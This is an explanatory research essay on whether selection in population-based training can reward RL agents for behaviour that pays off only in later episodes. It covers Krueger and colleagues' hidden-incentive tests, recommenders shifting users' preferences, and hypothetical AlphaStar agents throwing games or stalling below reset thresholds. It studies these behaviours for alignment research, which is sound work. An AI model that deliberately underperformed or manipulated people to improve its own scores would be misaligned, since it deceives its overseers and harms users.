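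An outer loop can also change how well an agent learns across time without changing how much later rewards count. In the 2017 PBT experiments on DeepMind Lab's 3D tasks, Jaderberg and colleagues let selection adjust the unroll length of agents with recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. The unroll length is the number of steps the network runs before the algorithm works back through them to update the weights.

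Suppose an agent sees the goal of a maze at step 10 and needs to remember the goal's location at step 40. If both steps fall within one unroll, the update can directly strengthen whatever stored the location. With an unroll of five steps, the network may still carry the memory forward, but the update cannot carry credit for the later success back to the step where the location was stored.

The agents started with unrolls of between 5 and 50 steps. On a maze task that required remembering where the goal was, selection gradually lengthened the unrolls. The best of 40 agents reached 149 per cent of human performance, compared with 114 per cent without PBT. The gain can't be credited to unroll length alone, because the learning rate and the push towards varied actions evolved too. On this maze, as in the average over four tasks, copying hyperparameters helped only when the weights were copied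 too.

The Capture the Flag agents had another such setting, τ. Their networks had a fast part that updated at every step and a slow part that updated every τ steps and helped predict what would happen before its next update. Selection adjusted τ between about 5 and 20 steps, or a third of a second to 1.3 seconds. Jaderberg and colleagues plot the population's average τ over training but draw no conclusion from whether it rose or fell.

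Only agents with both timescales learned to wait in the opponents' base for the flag to reappear, which shows that having a slow part mattered. But the researchers built in the two timescales, so this is evidence for the network's design, not for selection on τ. Also, τ doesn't measure how far ahead an agent plans, since a memory that updates once a second can still support a plan lasting minutes.

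### Recent methods

Researchers still let selection set the discount factor. Zheng and colleagues (2025) used *EvoRL*, a software framework that combines evolution with reinforcement learning, to run PBT with 128 agents on simulated bodies that learn to move. The discount factor could range from 0.86466 to 0.99999. By the rule of thumb, this gives a horizon of 7 to 100,000 steps, so the search covered almost everything from near-reflexive behavior to planning over a whole episode.

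Gradient learning can also adjust an agent's planning horizon, without a population. In *AdaGamma* (2026), a small additional network learns during the same training run to choose a discount factor for each situation the agent meets. The horizon can then vary within an episode, whereas under PBT it changes only when one agent copies another.

### Where the horizon stops

Whatever its value, the discount factor only weights rewards within the return, and the return ends with the match. In the 2019 soccer game, the weights work out as follows:

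| Discount factor | Approximate look-ahead | Weight of a reward 5 seconds later | Weight of a reward 45 seconds later | Weight of a reward in the next match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 seconds | 0.003% | practically 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 5 seconds | 37% | 0.01% | 0 |
| 0.999 | 50 seconds | 90% | 41% | 0 |
| 1 | The whole match | 100% | 100% | 0 |

With a discount factor of 0.999, the rule of thumb gives a horizon five seconds longer than the match, but those five seconds do not extend into the next match. AlphaStar used a discount factor of 1, so selection could not have lengthened its horizon by raising the discount factor.

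The designers decide when an episode ends. In the 2019 game, a goal ended the match. In the humanoid version, the players and the ball return to random positions after a goal, but the match continues until the 45 seconds are up. Credit stops only at the end of the episode, so an action before a goal can earn credit for what happens after the restart, even though the restart looks much like a new match to the players.

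Raising a soccer agent's discount factor would not teach it to make its next opponent easier to beat, even if its actions in one match could have that effect. Any pressure towards such behaviour would have to come from the comparison between agents, which covers hundreds of matches.

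## Can selection reward behaviour that pays off only in later episodes?

Selection can reward behaviour that helps only in later episodes, at least in small test environments. In 2020, Krueger and colleagues built learners whose update rule credited each action only with the reward from the same step. Without population-based training (PBT), these learners almost always took an immediate gain that led to a larger loss one step later. When the researchers added PBT and left the rewards unchanged, the learners often gave up the gain. This experiment is the most direct test of the question, but how far it applies to other systems depends on how the researchers built the environments.

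### Present, revealed and pursued incentives

An incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would raise a learner's score. The incentive is revealed to a learner if, given enough capacity and training, the learner would come to behave that way more often than chance. Otherwise, it is hidden from that learner. A learner pursues the incentive if it actually behaves that way.

In the news recommender example, there is an incentive to drive away hard-to-predict readers, but it stays hidden when the recommender gets credit only for its current prediction. PBT can reveal this incentive because it compares recommenders after their audiences have had time to change. Even then, a recommender might not drive readers away, perhaps because it can't learn which articles do so or because better predictions raise its score more.

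A recommender may still change its readers' tastes by accident even when the incentive to do so is hidden from it. Krueger and colleagues often prefer hiding that incentive to adding one for keeping tastes fixed, because people also change their minds after hearing good arguments.

Negative results are hard to interpret because a learner that ignores an incentive may be too weak to find it. The researchers therefore designed environments so simple that any learner would pursue an incentive that was revealed to it. They call these unit tests, after the small checks programmers run on single pieces of code. A learner fails if it pursues the incentive that was supposed to stay hidden.

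### A game against one's past self

In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate. Krueger and colleagues used a version with one player, whose opponent at each step is its own previous action:

| | Cooperate now | Defect now |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperated at the last step | 0 | +1/2 |
| Defected at the last step | −1 | −1/2 |

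Defecting always gives 1/2 more reward than cooperating at the current step, but it puts the agent in the bottom row at the next step, where both rewards are lower by 1. Constant cooperation therefore averages 0 per step, and constant defection averages −1/2.

The agent's policy is a single number that sets its probability of defecting, and the agent has no information about its previous action. It learns by REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method that makes an action more likely in proportion to the reward that follows. With a discount factor of 0, each action is credited only with the reward from its own step, so each step stands in for an episode. Cooperation earns more in the long run, but it counts as failure here because the test is whether a learner meant to be myopic stays myopic.

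As Carlsmith understands policy-gradient methods in *Scheming AIs* (2023), they strengthen actions that earn more within an episode, but not whatever led to a good episode. He therefore thinks that, for at least some algorithms, it is wrong to expect even this learner to drift towards cooperation because an agent that cooperates keeps finding itself in the better row and collecting higher rewards. He is unsure about an agent that can't tell which kind of episode it is in, because a good episode would bring more reward than it expected.

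In this game, an agent that cooperated at the last step gets 1 added to its current reward whether it now cooperates or defects. The bonus therefore reinforces whichever action the agent happens to take. Because the agent's choice cannot depend on its previous action, these effects cancel on average. The remaining difference of 1/2 within each row favours defection, and the learners without an outer loop did learn to defect.

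### Adding population-based training

Krueger and colleagues then trained populations of such learners with PBT. After each selection interval, the bottom fifth copied the top fifth, and then all learners' learning rates mutated, whereas in the original method only the copies mutate. A learner's score counted only its reward at the last step of the interval.

Many populations now mostly cooperated. A comparison of populations of 10, 100 and 1,000 learners showed that the effect needed large populations and short intervals between rounds of selection. A larger population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, which copying can then spread. Selection has to be frequent because gradient learning keeps pushing every learner back towards defection.

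Because PBT copies policies as well as learning rates, it can directly select a habit of cooperating, even though the inner loop would never have produced it.

### Why comparing agents after every step doesn't help

Suppose a whole population defects and one learner starts cooperating at the beginning of a two-step interval. It earns −1 and then 0, while the others earn −1/2 at each step. Only the last step counts towards the score, so the cooperator ranks first and is copied. It ranks first because the score includes the benefit of its first action but leaves out the cost. The outer loop's longer timescale is the more obvious explanation, but it may not be the whole one.

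But PBT also produced cooperation when the interval was a single step, so that copying after every action depended only on the learners' latest rewards. A longer timescale can't explain that. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also relies on a correlation between a learner's current policy and the state it inherits from its own past. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated a step ago too, so it is probably in the better row.

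They illustrate this with five learners that follow fixed policies and do no gradient learning. All five cooperate until one starts to defect. After each step, the lowest scorer copies the policy of the highest, but each place in the population keeps its own history. The paper traces the first two steps, and the rest follow from the same rules, with ties broken arbitrarily:

| Step | Place 1 | Place 2 | Places 3 to 5 | Copying after the step |
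|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperates, 0 | Cooperate, 0 | Place 2 copies place 1 |
| 2 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, +1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Place 1 copies place 2, but both already defect |
| 3 | Defects, −1/2 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Place 1 copies a cooperator |
| 4 | Cooperates, −1 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Place 1 copies a cooperator, which changes nothing |
| 5 | Cooperates, 0 | Defects, −1/2 | Cooperate, 0 | Place 2 copies a cooperator |

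Defection gains 1/2 once in each place it reaches and then loses 1/2 at every step, so it soon dies out. A copy inherits the policy but not the good state that made it successful. At step 4, for example, the new cooperator in place 1 earns −1 because the previous policy there defected.

These rules preserve cooperation that is already common, but under them cooperation would not spread from a single learner. In a population of defectors, the first learner to cooperate scores −1 and loses its place immediately. This problem did not arise in the experiments because the learners started with random policies, about half of which favoured cooperation.

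Comparing agents after every episode, to make the selection horizon no longer than the credit horizon, does not keep PBT myopic in this game. Shorter intervals between comparisons produced more cooperation.

### Testing the two explanations separately

To test whether a longer timescale is enough to produce cooperation without PBT, Krueger and colleagues used REINFORCE as the outer loop as well. This loop adjusted the policy to increase the sum of rewards over the last T steps, with no ranking or copying. Cooperation appeared only when T was greater than 1. The timescale explanation predicts this, because at T = 1 the sum contains only the present reward.

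The correlation experiment used Q-learning with a discount factor of 0 and no outer loop. This learner keeps an average of the rewards that have followed each action and takes the action with the higher average, except that one time in ten it chooses at random. If both rows of the reward table were equally common, the average would be 0 for defecting and −1/2 for cooperating, so the learner would defect.

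However, the learner's own habits determine which row it is in. During a run of cooperation, most cooperative actions follow other cooperative actions, so their average rises towards 0. A random defection then earns +1/2 and may raise the average for defecting above the average for cooperating. If so, the learner switches to defecting, earns −1/2 for each defection after the first, and returns to cooperation once the average for defecting has fallen far enough.

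In three of the five runs plotted in the main text, the learner settled into this pattern and cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time. In those runs, the averages for cooperating and defecting stayed close together, at about −0.07. In the runs where the learner defected, the average for defecting ended at about −0.45 and the average for cooperating at about −0.92. The behaviour persisted when the researchers extended runs from 3,000 steps to 50,000.

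Three out of five overstates how often this happens. Across all 30 runs, including those five, ten learners mostly cooperated. The researchers also had to set the initial state to cooperation and give the learner an artificial memory of earning −1/2 for defecting. Without that kind of favourable start, it always learned to defect.

A longer timescale and correlation can each produce cooperation alone, although the evidence for correlation comes from a delicate set-up. Both could operate under PBT at intervals longer than one step, but the controls do not measure how much each contributes there.

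### Accepting errors now for easier predictions later

In the other unit test, the learner predicts two random numbers at each step and loses points according to its squared errors. The second number always has mean 0 and variance 1. The first has mean 0 and variance σ², unless the learner's last prediction for the second number was above 0.5, in which case the first number is exactly 0.

Predicting 0 for both numbers minimizes expected squared error at the current step. Predicting just over 0.5 for the second number raises its expected squared error from 1 to about 1.25, but reduces the expected error on the first number at the next step from σ² to 0. This lowers total expected error in the long run whenever σ² is greater than 0.25, though a learner that gets credit only for its current error is not rewarded for this.

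The results were similar to those in the game. Ordinary gradient descent passed the test, while PBT with large populations often produced learners whose predictions had larger errors now but made the next prediction easier. PBT again scored learners only on the last step of each interval. Hidden incentives can therefore appear in ordinary prediction, where nobody has asked the system to influence anything.

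Research on performative prediction studies the same kind of exchange. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, writes D(θ) for the data that arise after people deploy a model with parameters θ. The designer can then choose a model with a low performative risk, which is its average loss on the data it brings about:

E[ℓ(θ, z)], with z drawn from D(θ)

*On the Impact of Performative Risk Minimization for Binary Random Variables* (2025) analyses the effects over time of minimising performative risk when the outcome is binary. Doing so can make predictions more biased or push the event's frequency towards an extreme, because an event that almost always or almost never happens is easy to predict. The designer deliberately includes the model's influence in that objective, whereas in the unit test the inner loop's objective left it out and selection reintroduced it.

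### A simulated news site

Krueger and colleagues next tried a more elaborate environment, a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. They call it an extremely crude representation of reality. At each step, a user arrives, and loyal types arrive more often. The recommender predicts what the user will click and puts one type of article at the top. The user then clicks according to their interests.

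When the recommender shows an article, the user type becomes more or less loyal depending on how much it likes that article, and its interest in similar articles rises. Both changes last, so the recommender can make later clicks easier to predict by changing who visits the site or what they like.

The researchers compared 20 recommenders under PBT with 20 that trained separately, and repeated this in 20 trials with matching random seeds. Each recommender had its own simulated public, and all the publics started the same. PBT selected on accuracy every ten steps and copied only weights, without mutating hyperparameters.

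With PBT, the recommenders became accurate sooner. Their audiences and their users' interests also changed faster, and interests changed more overall. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user usually dominated each site.

A recommender that predicts well also tends to show people articles they like, which changes the audience even if selection favours only good predictions. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared recommenders at equal levels of accuracy. PBT produced less drift than separate training when accuracy was below 60 per cent, and more when it was above. They conclude that only fairly strong recommenders take advantage of the incentive.

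This comparison is less conclusive than the unit tests because it pools results from all stages of training, so two recommenders with the same accuracy may have reached it at different times with different audiences. The pattern also depended on the environment's settings. It held when user types started out about equally common and the audience changed faster than individual interests did.

### Rotating learners between environments

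Krueger and colleagues also proposed a remedy called context swapping. It trains several learners in parallel, each in its own copy of the environment, and moves each one to a different copy at every step. If there are more copies than steps in a selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next round of selection.

In the game, a learner that cooperates gives up 1/2 and leaves the good state to whichever learner arrives next, which gains 1. PBT ranks learners against one another, so cooperating hurts a learner's rank both by lowering its own score and by raising a rival's. A learner that defects keeps the 1/2, and another learner misses out on the gain of 1.

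Rotation reduced undesired behaviour in both unit tests to nearly the level of learners without an outer loop. It also left no Q-learner cooperating most of the time, because a learner's current action no longer indicated what state it would find next.

The exceptions were small populations with short intervals. With ten learners and an interval of one step, cooperation still occurred up to 20 per cent of the time. Krueger and colleagues do not explain this, but one possible explanation is kinship. When two of ten learners become copies at every step, a lineage can soon fill neighbouring places in the rotation. The learner that benefits from cooperation may then be a close relative with the same policy, so the lineage benefits even though the learner that cooperated does not.

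In the simulated news site, rotation had no clear effect on the drift under PBT, and without PBT it mainly made learning harder. Once the publics had diverged, a recommender that suited one could be wrong for the next. Rotation therefore suits environments that stay similar, and it assumes that what happens in one copy doesn't affect the others. It would be hard to apply to a real news site with only one public.

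### Later work

No other group appears to have published a replication of the PBT experiments. Later research has mostly studied other ways a system can gain by changing the people or data it deals with.

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, study recommenders that optimise over a long horizon and so have a direct incentive, even without an outer loop, to make users' preferences easier to satisfy. The researchers propose training a model on records of past behaviour to predict how preferences change. Designers can then estimate a recommender's effects before releasing it and penalise shifts outside a range they consider safe, for example the range of changes that would have happened anyway.

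*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) gives a formal test for this kind of incentive. An objective creates an incentive to influence people if every optimal policy makes their preferences develop differently than they would if the system did nothing. In Krueger and colleagues' terms, this test determines whether an incentive is present. Whether training reveals the incentive also depends on the method, since the same rewards gave different results with and without PBT.

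Delayed effects can also return through the reward, for instance when they influence the overseer's judgement, which Farquhar and colleagues add to the reward at each step. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), which reproduces and extends their work, considers an automated research system whose overseer approves experiments because they gave statistically significant results. Such approval brings back the pressure towards false discoveries that the short horizon was meant to remove. An overseer who checks only that the system followed the planned procedure avoids this problem but may be too strict to allow any discoveries.

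*Non-myopia stories* suggests that engineers may act as an outer loop when they try several training set-ups and keep the one that works best. This selection may be too weak to matter because engineers compare fewer models than PBT does, and the post calls for experiments to find out.

Krueger has also proposed running the game on language models, in the forum post *Testing for consequence blindness in LLMs using the HI-ADS*. This is difficult because the game tests learning algorithms, and a language model has already been through most of its training. A researcher could describe the goal in a prompt, but the model's answer might depend on the wording, and a model that cooperates may only be imitating far-sighted people in its training data. Krueger thinks it would be more informative to train the model further on the game with a discount factor of 0. He would be much more worried by a model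 that still cooperated, although a model with the 2020 paper in its training data might recognise the test. The post proposes these experiments but reports no results.

### What the environments had built in

In all three environments, something carries over from one step to the next. The game keeps the agent's last action, the prediction test a hidden state, and the news site its users' loyalty and interests. Krueger and colleagues deliberately built in these connections and asked whether an outer loop would make learners exploit them.

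The effect should disappear without the connections. If the game chose the "previous action" at random before each step, cooperating would still reduce the immediate reward by 1/2 but would bring no later benefit. Comparing learners over more steps would only add up these losses, and a learner's current policy would no longer be correlated with the row it was in. Selection would favour defection, as gradient learning does. In StarCraft, the map resets after each match, so any benefit would have to reach later matches in some other way.

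The behaviour was also very easy to find. Each policy was a single number, so changing that number was enough to make it cooperative, and about half of the random starting values already favoured cooperation. In a game like StarCraft, some agent would have to stumble on a complicated habit that helps in later matches before copying could spread it.

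## What could carry a benefit from one league match to later ones?

A StarCraft match leaves no bases or armies behind, but the league around it keeps records and goes on learning. In AlphaStar's league, five things outlast a match, and an agent's play can affect all of them:

| What carries over | How play can change it | Who could gain later | Outer loop that could reward it |
|---|---|---|---|
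| The learner's weights | Choices in a match determine what the agent learns from | The agent and any copies of it | PBT, if the new skill shows by the next comparison |
| Win-rate estimates | Results shift the estimates used for matchmaking | The agent, if it draws easier opponents | One that selects on raw average win rate |
| Frozen players | Success can bring the next freeze forward | Agents that practise against the frozen copy | One that scores an agent by how much others improve |
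| Opponents' learning | Opponents adapt to how the agent plays | The agent, if its opponents pick up bad habits | PBT, if the agents meet again before the next comparison |
| Timing of freezes and resets | Passing a 70 per cent win rate can trigger both | An exploiter that puts off its reset | One that carried the exploiter's weights past the reset |

Gradient learning gives no credit for these later benefits, because the return ends with the match result. The published October 2019 league also had no outer loop that copied successful learners, so the last column describes what a designer could add.

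### How each of these works

An agent's weights carry what it has learned into later matches, so an experiment that loses matches now can still help it later. Vinyals and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned to fight with ground units. If it tries air units, it will use them badly at first and win less often, so the match results discourage the experiment even if air units would eventually make the agent stronger. The designers therefore used human data to maintain a wide range of strategies. PBT could also favour an agent that happened to experiment, provided that the new skill raised its score before a better-scoring agent replaced it.

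The coordinator's win-rate estimates determine which frozen players an agent meets, and separate programs play extra matches to keep those estimates up to date. A single result usually has very little effect on them because a main agent plays more than half a million matches between frozen copies. AlphaStar makes a decision every 0.37 seconds on average, so a ten-minute match has about 1,600 steps, and the frozen copies are 2 billion steps apart. An agent would need a lasting habit to noticeably change which opponents it meets.

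Frozen players mainly benefit the agents that practise against them. In the league described in *An Empirical Study on Google Research Football Multi-agent Scenarios* (2023), an exploiter trains against the newest main agent, adds a copy of itself to the population, and starts afresh in the next generation. The copy is meant to help the main agent fix its weaknesses, but by the time it does, a new learner has replaced the exploiter that produced it.

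AlphaStar's league keeps all its frozen players, but some leagues discard the weak ones. In the poker system *AlphaExploitem*, a new copy enters the league only if its Elo rating is higher than that of the lowest-rated member, which it replaces. This selects copies by success, but they serve only as opponents, and a single agent does all the learning.

An agent can also influence what its opponents learn, even in matches from which, according to *Setting `policies_to_train` on a per-episode granularity*, it learns nothing itself. For example, if the Terran main agent plays an unsound opening in a match arranged for the Protoss main agent, the Protoss agent may learn a reply that works only against that opening. The Terran agent could benefit when they meet again, but it gets no credit for this. A main exploiter has even less influence of this kind, because its play affects the main agents'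 training only through its frozen copies.

AlphaStar has no memory of earlier matches, so one match can't directly affect later ones through what the players remember. The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* has a record of previous hands, and so do the frozen copies it plays against. A bluff in one hand could therefore change how the opponent plays the next one.

### Throwing games to get easier opponents

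The simplest way for an agent to gain from losing is through matchmaking. The following example is hypothetical, with no known case in AlphaStar.

Take the learner from the earlier example of prioritized fictitious self-play (PFSP), which beats its three opponents with probability 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Under the squared weighting that DI-engine uses for main agents, 71 per cent of its matches are against the hardest opponent. Now suppose it throws games to the easiest opponent until its win rate there is also 0.5:

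| Opponent | Win rate before | Share of matches before | Win rate after | Share of matches after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest | 0.9 | 1% | 0.5 | 22% |
| Middle | 0.5 | 28% | 0.5 | 22% |
| Hardest | 0.2 | 71% | 0.2 | 56% |
| **Average win rate** | **29%** | | **33%** | |

The agent now does worse against one opponent and no better against the others, yet it wins more often overall. With the new mix of opponents and no thrown games, it would win 42 per cent of its matches. Throwing games lowers that by about 9 points, which is still 4 points above its starting win rate.

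Gradient learning does not reward the agent for raising its average win rate by losing to the easiest opponent, because it treats the mix of opponents as fixed. In any match against that opponent, throwing the game turns a likely +1 into a −1, so the update pushes the agent towards winning. At the starting point, raising the win rate against this opponent by one percentage point directly adds about 0.01 points to the average win rate, but takes away about 0.14 points by making the draw harder, and gradient learning responds only to the direct effect.

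An outer loop that selected on the average win rate would favour an agent that threw games, but it would also favour one that had never learned to beat the easy opponent reliably. An agent that beat the easiest opponent every time would average only 28 per cent, slightly less than at the start. Selection could therefore preserve ordinary weaknesses even if no agent lost on purpose.

The gain is limited. The average peaks at just over 33 per cent when the win rate against the easiest opponent is about 0.55, and it is back to 29 per cent if that rate falls to 0.3.

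An agent could gain more from this trick if the coordinator's estimates lagged behind its current play. It could throw games early in a selection interval, then play the easier mix of opponents at full strength and win 42 per cent of its matches until the estimates caught up. A score that covered only the last few matches would miss the earlier losses, much as the score in the experiments by Krueger and colleagues left out the reward an agent gave up with its first cooperative step.

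Scoring the agent separately against each opponent removes the advantage. If all three opponents count equally, throwing games lowers its score from 53 to 40 per cent. The Elo ratings that DeepMind used for selection in Capture the Flag and simulated soccer also offer some protection, because a loss to a weak opponent lowers a rating more than a loss to a strong one. The protection is incomplete in a game with rock-paper-scissors cycles, where a single rating can't describe every match-up and may depend on which opponents the agent plays.

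The trick would be harder in a real league. The agent would have to recognise the easy opponent from its play, since it would gain nothing by losing on purpose to the hard one. It would also need to lose to many players. If the league had 300 frozen players at each of the three win rates, losing on purpose to only one easy player would lower the hardest group's share of matches by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

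### Exploiters whose success ends their line

The coordinator resets a main exploiter as soon as it passes the 70 per cent mark, so success ends its line early. An exploiter that passes the mark after 1 billion steps has trained for about five and a half hours. Had it stayed at 69 per cent, it could have continued for the full 4 billion steps, or about 22 hours.

An exploiter could therefore last longer by losing a few games whenever it came close to the threshold. But gradient learning rewards every win, so it pushes the exploiter past 70 per cent if it can. Selection can't build up a habit of stalling either, because the next exploiter starts from the same supervised weights whether the previous one succeeded quickly, stalled or failed. Over the 44 days, each of the three main-exploiter places went through at least 47 exploiters.

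A league exploiter has a one in four chance of being reset at each freeze, so its line lasts four freezes on average. About one line in three survives four freezes, and one in eighteen survives ten. If all six league exploiters had always run to their time limits, they would have gone through roughly 140 lines during training, and the longest would probably have lasted about 20 freezes, or nine days.

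These long-lived exploiters had more time to learn, but they survived by luck. A line that has already survived ten freezes is still expected to last four more. Beating the whole league early slightly shortens a line's training time, because the exploiter then faces its next chance of a reset sooner.

Han and colleagues point out that AlphaStar's league exploiters kept getting stronger over the run despite these resets, and conclude that an exploiter can catch up quickly from the supervised weights. The later exploiters could not have inherited skills from lines that had ended, but they trained against a stronger league. Earlier exploiters may have influenced them by improving the main agents whose frozen copies the later exploiters had to beat.

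In Tencent's TStarBot-X, by contrast, evolutionary exploiters inherit from their most successful predecessors. Successful lines therefore continue, and selection could build up whatever habits help an exploiter's frozen copy keep winning.

In the adaptive version, a new exploiter can inherit weights only from an earlier exploiter that wins between 20 and 50 per cent of its matches against the main agent. In an example from Han and colleagues, the second exploiter in a run wins more than half of its matches, so the third can't inherit from it and starts afresh. The main agent then learns to resist the second exploiter, whose win rate falls to 48 per cent. The fourth exploiter then inherits the second's weights.

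Under this rule, an exploiter that stayed just below 50 per cent could have a successor immediately, while a stronger one had to wait. Selection could then favour exploiters that won slightly less often than they could, even though the learning rule rewards every win. Han and colleagues do not report this behaviour.

### When could selection favour helping relatives?

In the cases discussed so far, the agent that makes the sacrifice is also the one that might benefit. A lineage could also gain if one member's sacrifice helped another member. Biologists explain much of the altruism in nature this way, and PBT also produces many related agents.

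The standard condition is Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist William Hamilton. A habit of helping spreads when

rb > c

where c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the recipient, and r is how related they are. Costs and benefits are measured in offspring, which in PBT means copies.

In a single match of StarCraft, an agent can help its opponent only by letting it win. One side's gain is the other's loss, so if wins translated directly into copies, b would equal c. Hamilton's rule, rb > c, would then require r to be greater than 1, which is impossible. Even if the two agents were identical copies, losing on purpose would only move a win from one to the other.

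But copying rules don't convert wins into copies so evenly. Suppose a population has ten agents, and the bottom two copy the top two. One agent is in sixth place, and a relative is in third, just behind second. If the sixth-placed agent loses a match to its relative, the relative may move up to second and gain a copy, while the loser stays in sixth, well clear of the bottom two. In that case, the lineage gains a copy that would otherwise have gone to the agent that dropped to third.

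This works only at certain positions in the ranking. If the relative is in the middle of the population, the extra win may make no difference, and a helper close to the bottom may lose its place. If the agent that drops to third is also a relative, the lineage gains nothing. Agents that can't see the rankings would have to follow a general habit of losing to relatives, and the gains and losses from that habit could easily cancel out.

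Practice is a more promising form of help. If a relative learns something useful from a match, the helper loses at most that one match, but the relative could win many later ones against other lineages. Because the relative can gain much more than the helper loses, whether selection favours such help depends mainly on their relatedness, r.

### Why a population of relatives can still have a relatedness of zero

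After many rounds of copying, every agent in a PBT population may descend from one founder. This shared ancestry isn't enough for selection to favor helping, because Hamilton's rule measures relatedness against the population average. Selection for helping depends on whether fellow helpers are more likely than other agents to receive the help.

For a habit that an agent either has or lacks, r is the probability that a helper's partner is also a helper, minus the probability that a non-helper's partner is one. Suppose 10 of the 30 agents in a population have inherited a habit of helping. With random pairing, a helper meets another helper in 9 of 29 cases (31 per cent), and a non-helper meets a helper in 10 of 29 (34 per cent). That makes r about −0.03, so selection doesn't favour helping, however large the benefit.

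If the system instead paired each agent with a close relative of the same type half the time, and at random otherwise, r would be about 0.48. Help would then spread if the recipient gained a little more than twice what the helper lost. Matchmaking that pairs agents of similar strength might have a similar but weaker effect, because a new copy starts out as strong as its parent. Physical arrangement can also matter, as it may have in the smallest populations that Krueger and colleagues rotated between environments.

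*A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism* (Waibel, Floreano and Keller, 2011) tested the rule on simulated robots controlled by small neural networks. Groups of eight robots pushed food items to a wall. For each item it delivered, a robot could keep a reward of c or give it up so that the other seven shared a benefit of b. Selection changed the networks' 33 connection weights over 500 generations, and the robots did not learn during their lives.

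The researchers varied relatedness (r) by putting different numbers of clones in each group. Eight identical robots gave r = 1, seven clones and one outsider gave about 0.75, and random groups gave 0. They ran 20 populations for each combination of five relatedness levels and five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b). In every case, sharing became common when r was greater than c/b and rare when r was smaller. When the two were equal, the robots kept sharing about half of the items, as they had at the start. Robots in random groups shared almost nothing even when the benefit was 100 times the cost.

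Other robot simulations had similar results. In *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots evolved to help often when their partner was always a clone. With random partners, they evolved to avoid helping, and did it less than they would have by accident. *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*, a review of the field, describes a similar result for teamwork. Related robots evolved to push heavy tokens together, even though this lowered their own scores, while unrelated robots collected small tokens that they could push alone.

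Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton's rule*, shows that the classical form of the rule works when costs and benefits are independent and additive. Waibel and colleagues designed their rewards that way, but under PBT's truncation rule the value of a win depends on an agent's rank. Van Veelen derives more general rules with extra terms for such cases. *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, a commentary on this work, notes that these rules describe selection meaningfully but can't predict its outcome, which has to be known in advance. For a league, Hamilton's rule is therefore more useful for identifying what matters, especially who meets whom, than for calculating whether a particular habit will spread.

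### Altruism under population-based training

In the closest experiment, *Evolving Intrinsic Motivations for Altruistic Behavior*, Wang, Hughes and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind used PBT to train a population of 50 agents on two games, with five agents playing in each 1,000-step episode. In both games, players earn a point for every apple they collect. In Cleanup, apples grow only if some players leave the field to clean a polluted water supply, which earns them nothing. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, so a group that picks too many too quickly soon runs out.

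PBT copied the policies and learning settings of agents with a high moving average of their own total points per episode. With no other changes, the agents failed to cooperate. The group's final total score was near 0 in Cleanup and about 400 in Harvest, which is what a group gets if everyone picks apples as fast as possible. Copying successful agents had filled the population with relatives, but because groups were random, helpers were no more likely than other agents to be grouped with helpers.

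The researchers then gave each agent an additional reward, calculated by a tiny neural network from how many points all five players had recently earned. Selection could change this network, so agents could evolve to find other players' success rewarding. They also tried grouping agents by how cooperative they had recently been:

| How the system grouped agents | Additional reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
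| At random | None | No cooperation |
| At random | Each agent's own evolved network | No improvement in Cleanup, moderate improvement in Harvest |
| By recent cooperativeness | None | No improvement |
| By recent cooperativeness | Each agent's own evolved network | Strong cooperation in both games |
| At random | One evolved network shared by the whole group | Strong cooperation in both games |

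Grouping agents by past behaviour links one episode to the next. In Cleanup, the system ranked agents by how much they had cleaned in their last episode. In Harvest, it ranked agents as more cooperative the further their scores fell below the average. An agent could therefore give up points now to get better partners later, much as the agent in the thrown-games example got easier opponents.

The agents' gradient learning gave them no credit for these better partners, and grouping alone had no effect. Cooperation appeared once selection could also change what the agents found rewarding. This suggests that selection can use a benefit that matchmaking carries from one episode to the next, at least when designers make the connection this strong. But agents that cleaned in one episode probably cleaned in the next too, so the experiment doesn't separate the reward for past behaviour from the advantage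 of grouping cooperators together.

The shared reward network worked without such matchmaking. In each episode, all five players used the same network, drawn from a separate population. Each policy was still selected on its own agent's score, but the reward network was selected on the group's total score. A network that made agents selfish lowered that total, so it was copied less often. Wang and colleagues explain that this turns the group's long-term success into a reward that each agent can learn from immediately. The agents' discount factor of 0.99 gave them a look-ahead of only about 100 steps, while selection counted points from the whole episode equally.

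The same method could not select among reward networks in one-on-one StarCraft. The two players' match rewards always add up to zero, so every network would get the same group score. In team games such as Capture the Flag, teammates win or lose together, so helping a teammate can benefit the helper even if the two are unrelated.

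## When does selection outweigh gradient learning?

In the cooperation experiment by Krueger and colleagues, gradient learning pushed every learner towards defecting, while selection copied learners that still cooperated. Selection outweighed gradient learning in some set-ups but not in others. A habit that gradient learning discourages can spread only if copying adds agents with the habit faster than training makes agents lose it.

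### The Price equation

George Price published an equation in 1970 that puts both effects on the same scale:

change in average z = Cov(w, z) + E(w × Δz)

Here z is how much of a trait an agent has. For a trait that an agent either has or lacks, z is 1 or 0, and its average is the share of agents with the trait. An agent's w is the number of copies it leaves at a round of selection, counting itself, and w averages 1 because the population size is fixed. Δz is the change in the trait within each of those copies before the next round. Cov is covariance, which is positive if agents with more of the trait leave more copies, and E is the average over the population.

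Under population-based training (PBT), the first term is the change in how common the trait is due to copying. The second is mainly the change in the trait within each lineage due to training between rounds. In *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, Frank (2025) classifies PBT as heritable learning because a copy starts from what its parent has learned. Copies therefore also inherit any damage that training does to a trait.

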